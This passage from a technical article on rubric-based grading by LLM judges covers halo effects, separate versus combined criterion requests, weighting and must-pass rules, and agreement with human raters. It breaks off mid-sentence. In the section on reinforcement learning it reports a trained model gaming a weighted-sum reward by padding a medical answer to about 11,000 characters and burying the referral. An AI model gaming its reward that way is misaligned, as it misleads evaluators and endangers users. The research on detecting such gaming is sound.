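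The two results also seem hard to reconcile if both describe single judgements. If the five scores were nearly identical on every question, the weights would hardly matter, and DeepSeek would have to be ignoring its own matching scores when it gave a verdict. More likely, the correlations describe scores averaged over many questions, where random variation cancels out. After the benchmark turned its judgements into a ranking of models, the aspects explained 99.8% of the variation. If so, the correlation of 0.93 means that models good at one thing are good at others, and it is little evidence of halo in the grading of any one answer.

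### Changing one aspect at a time

Damaging one aspect of a text and leaving the rest alone gets around the problem of real correlation. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, did this with the judges of the time. (NLG is natural language generation, the writing of text by software.)

When GPT-3.5 graded the news summaries in SummEval, its scores for different aspects correlated with each other much more than human experts' scores did. Its scores for one aspect, such as fluency, also sometimes matched the experts' scores for a different aspect better than their scores for the same one. The model's explanations may help explain both results, since they discussed other aspects even when the prompt asked only about fluency.

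The researchers then designed 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at one aspect. In one example, they edit a short summary about a man who wants to buy a tablet. One edit misspells several words, another deletes a sentence, and a third changes the tablet to a smartphone. Misspelling should lower the scores for grammar and for fluency, which includes grammar, but the summary is as informative as before. If the score for informativeness falls too, the judge has mixed up the aspects.

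Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts for these edits and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, an open model trained for grading. They found that even GPT-4 confused aspects with one another. GPT-4 also wrote the edits, and people checked a sample, but the edits didn't perfectly isolate one aspect. Deleting a sentence, for example, can make a summary less coherent as well as less informative. The judges scored one criterion at a time, so grading aspects in separate requests evidently doesn't always prevent a judge from confusing them.

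### Two newer judges on the same summaries

In November 2026, Haldar, Cho and colleagues returned to SummEval with newer models in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. They had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 grade all 1,600 summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, using a separate prompt for each aspect. SummEval also has ratings from three experts and five crowd workers for every summary. Because the models and people all graded the same texts, real correlation between the aspects can't explain differences between the graders.

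The researchers measured how well each source separated the criteria by calculating Krippendorff's alpha between pairs of criteria, treating the coherence and relevance scores, for example, as if they came from two graders. A high alpha is a bad sign here because it means two criteria received very similar scores.

| Source of the scores | Average alpha | Average size of alpha, ignoring the sign | Criteria with similar scores |
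|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.27 | Coherence with relevance; consistency with fluency |
| Crowd workers | 0.45 | 0.45 | All four |
| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | 0.34 | Most of all, coherence with fluency |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.06 | 0.21 | Coherence, fluency and relevance, weakly |

By this measure, both judges separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts did, and far more sharply than the crowd, but they grouped the criteria differently from the experts. The alpha between coherence and fluency scores was 0.53 for Gemma and −0.17 for the experts. Between consistency and fluency, it was −0.42 for Gemma and 0.43 for the experts.

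However, alpha is an awkward measure of halo because it depends both on how high the scores are and on whether they rise and fall together. Gemma gave high scores for consistency and much lower ones for fluency, which pushes alpha down even if the same summaries do best on both. The prompt's instruction to look for capitalisation errors may have caused the low fluency scores, since SummEval's summaries are all in lower case. The experts' pairing of consistency with fluency could also come partly from the high marks they gave most summaries on both. A rank correlation between the criteria would avoid this problem.

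Haldar and colleagues also looked inside the judges for features, patterns of internal activity that appeared more often on summaries the experts had rated high or low. They chose features for each criterion on two halves of the data. When both halves used the same criterion, the two sets of features overlapped by 86% for Gemma and 83% for Qwen. With different criteria, they overlapped by only 62% and 40%. The judges therefore seem to hold some information specific to each criterion. But part of the difference must come from the experts, whose ratings determined which features were chosen, and the study doesn't show that the judges use these features when they choose a score.

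### Removing overall quality from the correlation

Another approach is to estimate what scores a response's overall quality would lead one to expect, subtract them, and look for correlation in what remains. Suppose two graders score four Lisbon tours for accuracy and tone on a five-point scale:

| Tour | Expected score on both aspects | Grader 1: accuracy, tone | Grader 2: accuracy, tone |
|---|---|---|---|
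| First | 4 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Second | 4 | 3, 3 | 5, 3 |
| Third | 2 | 3, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Fourth | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Scores on the two aspects correlate at 1 for grader 1 and about 0.71 for grader 2. Grader 1's residuals, the differences from the expected scores, also correlate at 1, because whenever grader 1 is a point too generous or too harsh on accuracy, the same happens on tone. Grader 2's errors on accuracy are unrelated to the errors on tone, so the residual correlation is 0. Grader 2's raw correlation comes entirely from the first two tours being better.

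In practice, nobody knows the expected scores, so researchers estimate them from all the graders' scores together. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used a standard model from educational testing:

log(probability of level k / probability of level k − 1) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the grader, δ the difficulty of the aspect, ρ an adjustment for the repeat run, and τ the difficulty of the step up to level k. The average correlation between the residuals of different aspects measures halo.

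This measure is imperfect. A single number for quality can't represent an essay with excellent grammar and weak arguments, so some real differences between aspects end up in the residuals. And if a grader has good reasons to rate an essay higher than everyone else does, every aspect will have a positive residual, which looks just like a halo effect.

### Do models have more halo than people?

Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The audit's largest finding was about severity, but Sunkavalli also tested whether model judges have more halo than trained people. Twelve models graded 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scoring five competencies in a single reply. Raw correlations between the competencies were high, 0.48 to 0.79 for the models and 0.64 for the human scores, but Sunkavalli doesn't treat these as evidence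 of halo.

The models' residual correlations averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The ENEM data didn't identify individual human graders, so the planned comparison used trained raters of American school essays in English. Their residual correlations were 0.00 to 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another. The models' average exceeded the pooled human figure of 0.148 by 0.116, just above the threshold of 0.10 that the study had set.

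That comparison mixed two languages and two scoring guides. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the models grade the same American essays on the same traits as the human raters, and estimated everyone's residuals together. The result reversed:

| Essays | Models: median and range | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 (0.07–0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 (0.27–0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

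No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli finds no credible evidence of excess halo in the models and calls the underlying question unresolved. The matched check wasn't part of the original plan, and it might never have happened if the first comparison had come out the other way.

The human figures also depend on who else is in the analysis. The same raters had residual correlations of at most 0.26 when the analysis included only people, and at least 0.36 when it also included the models. This is probably because two raters analysed alone largely determine each essay's estimated quality, so their general impressions count as quality. With 11 models and two people, the estimate mostly reflects the models' scores, and a person who scores an essay higher overall than the models do will have positive residuals on every trait. Some of the humans' apparent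 halo may therefore be disagreement with the models, so these figures don't establish that models have less halo than people.

### What separate requests change

Sunkavalli then had six of the cheaper models grade 125 ENEM essays again, with a separate request for each competency. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models showed a decrease. This test was exploratory, but it is easier to interpret than the comparison with people because it compares the same models on the same essays.

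Some of the fall may come from random variation. When a model gives all five scores in a single reply, chance variation in that run can raise or lower them together. Five separate requests vary independently, so the residuals become less correlated even if the model's general impression of the essay affects every score as much as before. Either kind of improvement is useful for telling a student which skill to work on.

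Less halo doesn't necessarily mean more accurate scores, though. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a study mainly about cheaper alternatives to model judges, provides the best test of accuracy. Three inexpensive models graded 1,021 items, such as essays, chatbot replies and dialogues, from seven collections with human labels, divided into nine test sets. Each judge graded every item twice, once with a separate request for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single request. Either way, the judge gave a verdict on every criterion, 5,003 in all.

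Only four of the 27 combinations of judge and test set showed a statistically significant difference in accuracy between grading the aspects together and grading them separately. Sixteen were at parity, which the researchers defined as a difference reliably smaller than five percentage points, and seven were inconclusive. Grading with the whole rubric at once was more accurate in two of the four, by 5.9 and 6.1 points, both on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English. Grading each aspect in a separate request was more accurate in the other two, by 5.3 points on long answers to questions and 4.5 points on chatbot replies. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the two ELLIPSE results remained significant in the main test.

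The table pools the test sets for each judge:

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy with the whole rubric, in points | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| The same without ELLIPSE | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Verdicts that differed between the two methods | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differed when the whole-rubric request was repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
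| Cost of separate requests, relative to the whole rubric | 1.82 times | 1.79 times | 1.23 times |

Without ELLIPSE, none of the pooled differences is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the intervals are consistent with an average gain of at most about two points from separate requests. The two methods disagreed more often than two identical runs did, so the choice of method did change verdicts, but the changes made verdicts wrong about as often as they made them right.

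The ELLIPSE result suggests how grading traits together might even help. The judges graded these essays too harshly. With separate requests, Luna scored them 1.28 levels below the human labels on average and matched the labels only 14.1% of the time. With the whole rubric, the gap shrank to 1.05 levels. Luna's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax and from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary, but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. A halo effect could explain this by pulling the scores towards each other, raising the ones that were far too low and lowering one that had been about right, but Rao and Callison-Burch didn't measure halo.

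These results also may not apply to long rubrics. The test sets averaged between two and ten criteria per item, while ResearchRubrics, for example, has about 26 per prompt. With that many criteria, a judge might overlook some or rely more on a general impression.

### The cost of separate requests

Separate grading needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost less than twice as much. A judge has to reason about and explain every criterion either way, and this output made up most of the cost. Providers also charge less for instructions that repeat across requests. Without that discount, separate requests to Luna would have cost 2.36 times as much as grading the whole rubric at once. The ratio tends to grow with rubric length, reaching 2.47 for Gemini on dialogues with ten criteria each.

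A failed request loses fewer verdicts when it covers only one criterion. DeepSeek lost nine verdicts to nine failed requests when each criterion had its own request, but 24 verdicts to only five failed requests when each request covered the whole rubric.

Separate requests also let the rubric's author choose what information to give the judge for each aspect. Haldar and colleagues left the news article out of the fluency prompt, so a judge couldn't mark down a well-written sentence for contradicting it. In the Lisbon case, a judge grading tone doesn't need the list of streets with steps.

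### Criteria that depend on one another

Separate grading works best when each criterion makes sense without the others. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, requires that the score on one rubric item not depend on any other. Such criteria can still be correlated. For example, accurate tours may tend to be warmer, but a grader can judge a tour's warmth without knowing whether its facts are right.

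Many natural criteria break this rule. Suppose a Lisbon tour says "take the lift up to the castle", and the lift has closed. A judge checking the facts marks the tour as inaccurate. A judge that receives only the step-free criterion may believe the response and mark it "met", although the 78-year-old will find a staircase. A judge with the whole rubric can use what it learned about the lift in both verdicts. Both scores should fall here, even though one problem lowering two scores looks like halo.

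The opposite mistake is to count one fault twice. If a tour runs to 400 words because it describes every café at length, it fails the word limit. A separate judge of tone that isn't shown the length criterion may also mark it down as tiresome. Whether the second penalty is fair depends on what the rubric's author meant by tone, but a judge given both criteria can at least take into account that length is graded separately.

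Sometimes a judge can't score one aspect without considering another. In the Thai bar exam, the points for a correct conclusion depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a judge that saw only the conclusion couldn't award them.

Rao and Callison-Burch didn't select rubrics for such dependence, so their finding of similar accuracy may not hold where the dependence is strong. An author can often remove the problem by writing the condition into the criterion, for example "the route is step-free, using only lifts that are currently open". The judge then has to check whether the lifts are open, which repeats work but keeps the request self-contained. The author can also have accuracy graded first and pass the verdict to the judge of accessibility, although a mistake in the first verdict will then spread to the second. For the Lisbon rubric, the simplest arrangement is probably to grade accuracy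 and step-free access in one request and tone in another.

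## Weighting the criteria and combining them into one score

So far, the Lisbon scores have been the share of criteria met, which gives a warm tone as much influence as a route without stairs. Most rubrics that want to avoid this give each criterion points, with negative points for faults:

score = (points earned − penalties) / maximum positive points, limited to the range 0 to 1

The limit changes only negative results, which become 0. Penalties don't appear in the denominator, so a response earns no points for avoiding a fault. If a rubric has only penalties, there are no positive points to divide by, so Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric software starts at 1 and subtracts the fraction of the total penalty points that the response incurred.

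### How HealthBench scores a response

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses this formula. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation of an open-source version. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and every conversation counts equally in the final average, however many criteria it has, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026).

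In the documentation's example, a woman with diabetes is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why insulin is needed | 5 |
| Gives instructions for monitoring safety | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
| Recommends asking a professional about the dose | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly complex technical explanation | −2 |

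A response that meets the first four criteria and avoids both faults scores 22/22, or 1. The same response with invented clinical information would score 14/22, or 0.64.

A single conversation can score below zero. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinician asking about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding won't stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It also deducts 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The assistant built by the researchers' company mentioned fluids but didn't give a dose of clotting factor or tell the clinician to call for help, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25, or −0.12.

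An opening instruction to call for help would have raised the total by 20 points, to 17/25 or 0.68, because leaving it out both loses the 10 points and triggers the penalty. Such a large deduction may be right in an emergency, but anyone who reads only the 10-point criterion will underestimate it.

The rule for negative scores also affects a model's average. Inspect Evals averages the conversation scores first and then limits the result to the range 0 to 1. The pseudocode in Ravichandran and colleagues' paper limits each response's score before averaging. For two conversations that score −0.12 and 0.68, the first method gives 0.28 and the second 0.34. The second method also scores a harmful answer no lower than a useless one. Ravichandran and colleagues compare their assistant with published scores for other models, so if they ran the pseudocode as printed, some of the assistant's lead could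 come from limiting scores before averaging.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different formula, whose score can't go below zero. It gives credit for each fault avoided and adds the penalty points to the denominator. In the insulin example, an otherwise perfect response with invented information would get 24/32, or 0.75, instead of 0.64. A blank response would get 10/32, or 0.31, because it contains no invented information and isn't complicated.

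### The same verdicts with different weights

The Lisbon verdicts stay the same in every row of this table. Only the points change.

| Points for facts, rest stops, route, length, tone | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 8/14 | 7/14 |
| 5, 4, 4, 2, 1 | 8/16 | 9/16 |
| 5, 3, 3, 2, 1, and −4 for long staircases | 4/14 | 7/14 |

Raising the weights of the rest-stop and route criteria from 3 points to 4 each changes the winner from A to B, and the user's request doesn't make clear which weight is right. When the result depends on such a choice, the author should try several reasonable sets of weights and treat the responses as tied if the winner keeps changing.

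In the last row, A loses 4 points for a staircase after already missing the 3 points for a step-free route. It loses 7 points in all for the staircase, more than B loses for getting its facts wrong. A rubric author who wants stairs to count for that much can give the route criterion 7 points, which makes the priority visible. Penalties work better for faults that no positive criterion covers, such as pushing the user to buy a guided tour.

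### Faults that other points can't buy back

A weighted sum lets strength on one aspect make up for failure on another. With the weights 5, 3, 3, 2 and 1, a tour that meets every criterion except the step-free route gets a good score of 11/14, or 0.79, even though the user can't do the walk.

Aich and colleagues measured how cheap such a failure can be. They took the criteria that a simulated expert panel considered essential and calculated how much of the score a response keeps if it fails just one of them:

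share kept = 1 − (weight of the failed criterion / total weight of all criteria)

They used the essential criterion in each rubric that lowers the score least when failed. In rubrics written by human experts, a response that failed only this criterion kept 95% of the score on average. This is partly because the rubrics are long, since failing one of 20 equally weighted criteria always leaves 95%. Even so, few people who see a score of 95% would suspect that the response failed an essential criterion.

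A must-pass criterion prevents this by setting the whole score to zero when a response fails it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) does so if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. *CARE* (2026) applies this rule only to constraints meant to stop a model from gaming the rubric.

A cap is milder, because it limits the score without necessarily removing all credit. The Thai bar exam's regulation caps the score of an answer that reaches the correct conclusion through unusable reasoning. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, lists failures that force the lowest score on a five-point scale. It also sets a pass mark of 3 on each of its six rubrics.

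If the step-free route is a must-pass criterion, response A gets 0 and B keeps its score of 0.5. A cap of 0.4 for routes with stairs would lower A from 0.57 to 0.4. If accuracy is a must-pass criterion too, both responses get 0. Those scores are fair to the user, who shouldn't follow either plan, but they don't show which plan is closer to being usable.

Must-pass rules also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes. Suppose a rubric has five must-pass criteria and the judge is right about each of them 95% of the time, with independent errors. A flawless response would pass all five only 77% of the time. In a weighted sum, the same errors would usually lower the score by only a few points. Must-pass rules therefore suit a few criteria that are essential and easy to check.

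### What models learn from a weighted sum

The most direct evidence about compensation comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, this way on medical prompts and varied the rule for combining the criteria.

The researchers then tested the models on two kinds of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, the kind of rubric used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

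| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with changed weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with added failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

In the grouped versions, a response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. One group might cover ruling out an emergency, and another might cover advice on where to go for care.

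The model trained on a weighted sum answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text. The researchers had found a reason for such behaviour before any training, when they edited the untrained model's answers. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

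Changing the rule for combining scores helped, while changing the weights didn't, which supports the paper's argument that compensation does damage. But grouping the original criteria recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, and every trained model in the table stayed far below the untrained one. Points still add up across groups, so a model can gain by adding material. The benefit doesn't seem to come from strictness within a group, since a version with partial credit reached 36.3. The effect also depends on the task, as training on a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points in writing.

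A model in training produces thousands of responses and gradually learns easy ways to score points. Responses written without reference to the rubric aren't shaped by this process, so a weighted sum should be safer for grading them than for training a model.

### Letting the judge combine the criteria

A judge can also combine the criteria itself, as in holistic grading, instead of leaving this to a formula. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods by training another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts.

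For the formula, GPT-4o-mini checked each criterion separately. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls had a weight of 0.9 and were worded positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation". For the other method, the judge saw all the criteria with their labels and rated the response from 1 to 10.

Training on the judge's own rating gave the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as sometimes brittle but easier to interpret, and leave the choice to the user. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the combining rule, because the judge also read the criteria together in one condition and separately in the other. The overall score in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has the same limitation. A judge that reads the response as a whole may notice that a referral is buried even if no criterion mentions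 it.

Giving the judge importance labels for the criteria made little difference in a further test by Gunjal and colleagues. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the trained model scored 37.2% with the labels and 38.8% without them. It scored 34.9% with only the essential criteria, so the less important criteria helped.

A cleaner test keeps the verdicts the same and changes only the rule for combining them. *From Structure to Validity* tested four rules this way, including one that combined scores within each branch of a tree of criteria before combining the branches. Accuracy in choosing the better of two responses varied across the rules by 1.0 percentage point with one judge and by 1.9 points with another. The plain weighted sum was the best rule for the first judge and nearly the best for the second.

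*CriterAlign* (2026) found slightly larger differences when predicting which of two coding answers people preferred. Predictions were right 47.5% of the time with equal weights, 49.6% with weights chosen by a model, and 50.3% when the judge made the final choice itself. How the judge applied the criteria mattered much more here than how the results were combined. A related method that compared the two answers on each criterion, instead of scoring each answer separately, was right 61.8% of the time.

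*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) examined Pareto dominance, under which one essay beats another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule is more sensitive than some others because a disagreement about a single criterion can change the result, so human and model graders easily reach different conclusions. The rule wouldn't pick a winner between the Lisbon responses, since each is better on two criteria. The paper also found that splitting a holistic rubric into criteria didn't consistently improve agreement with people, partly because of how the criteria were recombined.

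For ordinary grading, the choice between reasonable rules seems to change average accuracy by only a few points. It can still change the result in a close case like the Lisbon one, but a fixed formula lets a reader see how that result was reached.

### Where the weights come from

Most rubrics get their weights from whoever wrote them, and even expert weights can be a weak guide to how much each criterion matters. In the rubrics that Aich and colleagues studied, the rank correlation between a criterion's weight and how essential a simulated panel judged it to be averaged only 0.195. Some of that mismatch may come from errors in the simulation.

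*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared equal weights with the official weights of the PointRubric benchmark. It measured how often each put a group of responses in exactly the right order, with each of two judges and five ways of combining scores. The official weights did better in four of the ten settings, worse in four and the same in two. However, the study defined the right order by the number of criteria each response met, which treats all criteria as equally important. Weights that express importance can't be expected to improve such a ranking, so this result is hardly evidence against them.

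Regression can recover weights from scores that people have already given. The college chemistry answers that Rao and Callison-Burch used had a total score and a verdict on each criterion, but no record of how many points each criterion was worth. They looked for the weights that best reproduced the teaching assistants' totals:

total score ≈ w₁ × verdict₁ + w₂ × verdict₂ + …

The resulting weights were close to whole numbers and explained at least 98.5% of the variation in scores on three of the four questions. They fit so well because the assistants had evidently been adding up points. Overall ratings of chatbot responses rarely follow such a simple rule.

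LLM-Rubric (2024) was an early attempt to learn how people combine aspects. It used a small neural network instead of a single set of weights. Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe it in *EcomWriteBench* as calibrated to individual annotators, so it can reflect that one person cares more about tone than another. A network can also learn that tone hardly matters when the facts are wrong, but people can't tell from it how much each criterion counts.

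Liang and colleagues learned ordinary weights from preference judgements instead. Their benchmark has 69 writing tasks from online retail, such as product descriptions and customer service replies, and 37 aspects, of which each task uses a subset. Three model judges score every relevant aspect from 0 to 10. For each pair of responses that retail workers compared, the preferred response's lead is

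lead = sum of (weight × difference in aspect score)

The method looks for weights that are never negative and that minimise

sum over all pairs of max(0, 1 − lead)²

A pair adds nothing to this sum if the preferred response leads by at least 1, and adds more the further the lead falls below 1. The method first rescales the score differences so that aspects with a wide spread don't dominate. A single task may have few comparisons, so another term keeps the task's weights close to those for its category, and the category's weights close to those for all tasks.

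The learned weights look sensible. Content got the most weight in customer service, style in user reviews, and format in food delivery recommendations, which have to fit a fixed display. On new queries, the weighted scores agreed with people's preferences 88.96% of the time, compared with 78.54% for a judge that gave one overall score. Both figures are higher than they would be on typical pairs, because the main experiments kept only pairs on which the annotators were unanimous. The 10-point gap combines the benefits of scoring aspects separately and of weighting them, but the learned weights did beat equal weights, even on tasks that weren't used to fit them.

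*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) also found that learned combinations of judges' scores beat fixed ones. Even a plain average of ten judges' scores did much better than the best single judge, explaining 49.8% of the variation in preference scores compared with 35.3%.

Weights learned from preferences can be too low for important requirements that responses seldom violate. If every Lisbon tour in the training data is step-free, no pair differs on that criterion, so its importance can't be learned from the data. The method might give it almost no weight, and a tour with a staircase would then lose almost no points. It is safer to have an expert set the weights for such requirements.

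### Equal weights with unequal influence

Giving two criteria the same weight doesn't give them the same influence on the score. Fan and colleagues show this for judges that express confidence, for example by giving a probability that a criterion is met. A criterion's real influence is

weight × (average score when the criterion is met − average score when it isn't)

Suppose a judge gives "under 200 words" an average score of 0.95 when it is true and 0.05 when it is false, but gives "the tone is warm" 0.60 and 0.40. The gaps are 0.90 and 0.20, so with equal weights, length has 4.5 times as much influence on the combined score as tone. Yes/no verdicts can create the same imbalance if the judge makes more mistakes on one criterion than on another, because each mistake narrows that criterion's gap.

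Fan and colleagues tried to even out the gaps by stretching them all to the same size, using the correct labels, but this made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Stretching tone's gap from 0.20 to 1 also multiplies the judge's random errors on tone by five.

Their own method limits extreme scores instead. It finds a typical low score and a typical high score for the group of responses, and moves any score outside that range to the nearer end. This raised Mistral-7B's result to 77.2%, but a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, improved only from 84.9% to 85.4% because its scores needed less correction.

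*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) objects to equal weights because they give an uncertain verdict as much influence as a confident one. Giving uncertain verdicts less weight would make scores steadier, but it would also shift them towards qualities that are easy to check, such as length and format, and away from tone and helpfulness, even if the user doesn't care about length.

### Overlapping criteria

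When two criteria overlap, whatever they share gets extra weight, even if the rubric's author didn't intend it. Suppose the Lisbon rubric uses the weights 5, 3, 3, 2 and 1, and its author adds "the plan allows for tiredness", also worth 3 points. Only B has rest stops, so only B is likely to meet the new criterion. B would then lead 10/17 to 8/17, although A was ahead before and the new criterion adds almost no new requirement. The author should merge the two overlapping criteria or split the original 3 points between them.

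Software can try to correct for overlap between criteria by adjusting their weights according to how strongly they are correlated. *From Structure to Validity* tested one such rule, and accuracy fell by 1.0 point with one judge and rose by 0.3 points with the other. Correlation is also a poor sign of redundancy, since a user may need two qualities that usually occur together.

### Criteria the judge can't assess

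With weighted criteria, the treatment of a single "cannot assess" verdict can decide which response wins. Response B has 7/14, or 0.50, because the judge found its facts to be wrong. Suppose B had been so vague that the judge couldn't check them:

| Treatment of the 5 points for facts | B's score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out of the total | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| Give half credit | 9.5/14 = 0.68 |
| Give no credit | 7/14 = 0.50 |

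Leaving the criterion out, as Rao and Callison-Burch did in most of their benchmark runs, would put a vague B well ahead of A's 0.57. That is reasonable if the judge lacked the information needed to check the response, such as a list of opening hours. If the response is too vague to check, giving it no credit for the criterion is fairer and avoids rewarding the model for being vague.

A related problem is that some conversations barely test an aspect. A routine administrative request, for example, may give an assistant little chance to show that it handles emergencies well. *PatientAgentBench* scores the aspect 4 out of 5 in such cases and reserves 5 for assistants that found and acted on something subtle. Every aspect then gets a score in every conversation, but if most conversations are routine, the rule pulls all the assistants' averages towards 4 and makes the assistants harder to tell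 apart.

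## How far graders agree when they use the same rubric

Physicians have graded some of HealthBench's responses against its criteria, so researchers can compare model judges with the physicians. Rao and Callison-Burch took a sample of these yes/no verdicts and treated the majority verdict as correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the majority 79.6% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 76.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna 70.4%.

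The kappa for each agreement rate depends on how often the graders said "met". If the physicians and Gemini each said it half the time, 79.6% agreement would give a kappa of 0.59. If they each said it 80% of the time, kappa would be only 0.36, and Luna's 70.4% would give 0.08. As with preference judgements, a grader can't reach 100% agreement because people disagree with each other.

HealthBench also has its own test for graders. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) ran five large models on it in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. All five scored above 0.6, within the range HealthBench's developers reported for solid judges. Such judges can still rank chatbots correctly if their mistakes affect every chatbot equally. But when 20% to 30% of verdicts differ from the physicians', a small imbalance in those mistakes is enough to change a close ranking.

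### Judges agree more with each other than with people

Seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's nine test sets use ordered scales. The table gives average quadratic-weighted kappas for the three models above and for Jev, a cheaper classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. The last column shows how well one human rater matched the average of the others.

| Test set | Judge with judge | Judge with human label | One person with the others |
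|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| FED (single dialogue turns) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| FED (whole dialogues) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| HelpSteer2 (chatbot replies) | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| USR (Topical-Chat replies) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| USR (PersonaChat replies) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On every set, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. But on four of the six sets with several raters, the judges matched the label better than a single rater matched the average of the others. This comparison slightly favours the judges, because the label averages every rater's score, while each rater is compared with an average that leaves out their own. Still, disagreement among the raters clearly explains much of why kappa was only 0.39 on the FED turns.

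HelpSteer2 has the widest gap, 0.66 against 0.31, and no human baseline. Its labels are an unusual standard to compare judges with. A rule that always gives the same answer matches the exact label 60.0% of the time, more often than any of the four judges, although its kappa would be zero. The correctness labels also correlate at 0.94 with the overall helpfulness labels, so a judge that assessed correctness separately from helpfulness would probably disagree with the correctness labels.

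The judges agree with each other partly because they all score harshly. On six of the seven sets, all four judges scored lower on average than the human raters. In ELLIPSE, the human raters gave 36.3% of their scores at level 4 or 5, the top of the scale, while no judge gave more than 4.2%.

The judges also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each set, 84 in all. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%. The human raters had disagreed on most of these items, so some of the "errors" are debatable. Still, the same score from three judges is much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. The median of the judges' scores never reliably beat the most accurate single judge.

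The people who rated these seven sets, however, followed each collection's original instructions, while the judges used rubrics that Rao and Callison-Burch had written for the study. If the original instructions told raters to overlook small grammatical slips, for example, the judges would not have received that instruction. The low agreement with people therefore reflects differences in instructions as well as in judgement. Giving the judges' rubrics to a new group of people would separate the two.

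The instructions probably aren't the whole explanation, though. Perplexity's Decider, another classifier, was given the same text as the other judges and matched the exact ELLIPSE label 51.0% of the time, close to the human raters' 51.4%. The language models matched it between 14% and 30% of the time. The study doesn't explain why the Decider did so well.

### Severity and why correlation misses it

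In Sunkavalli's audit, 12 judges scored Brazilian essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000 points. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below, a gap of 219 points. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Quadratic-weighted kappa, averaged over the five competencies, ranged from 0.18 to 0.38.

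Pearson correlation, the measure used here, misses severity just as rank correlation does, because it measures every score from that grader's own mean:

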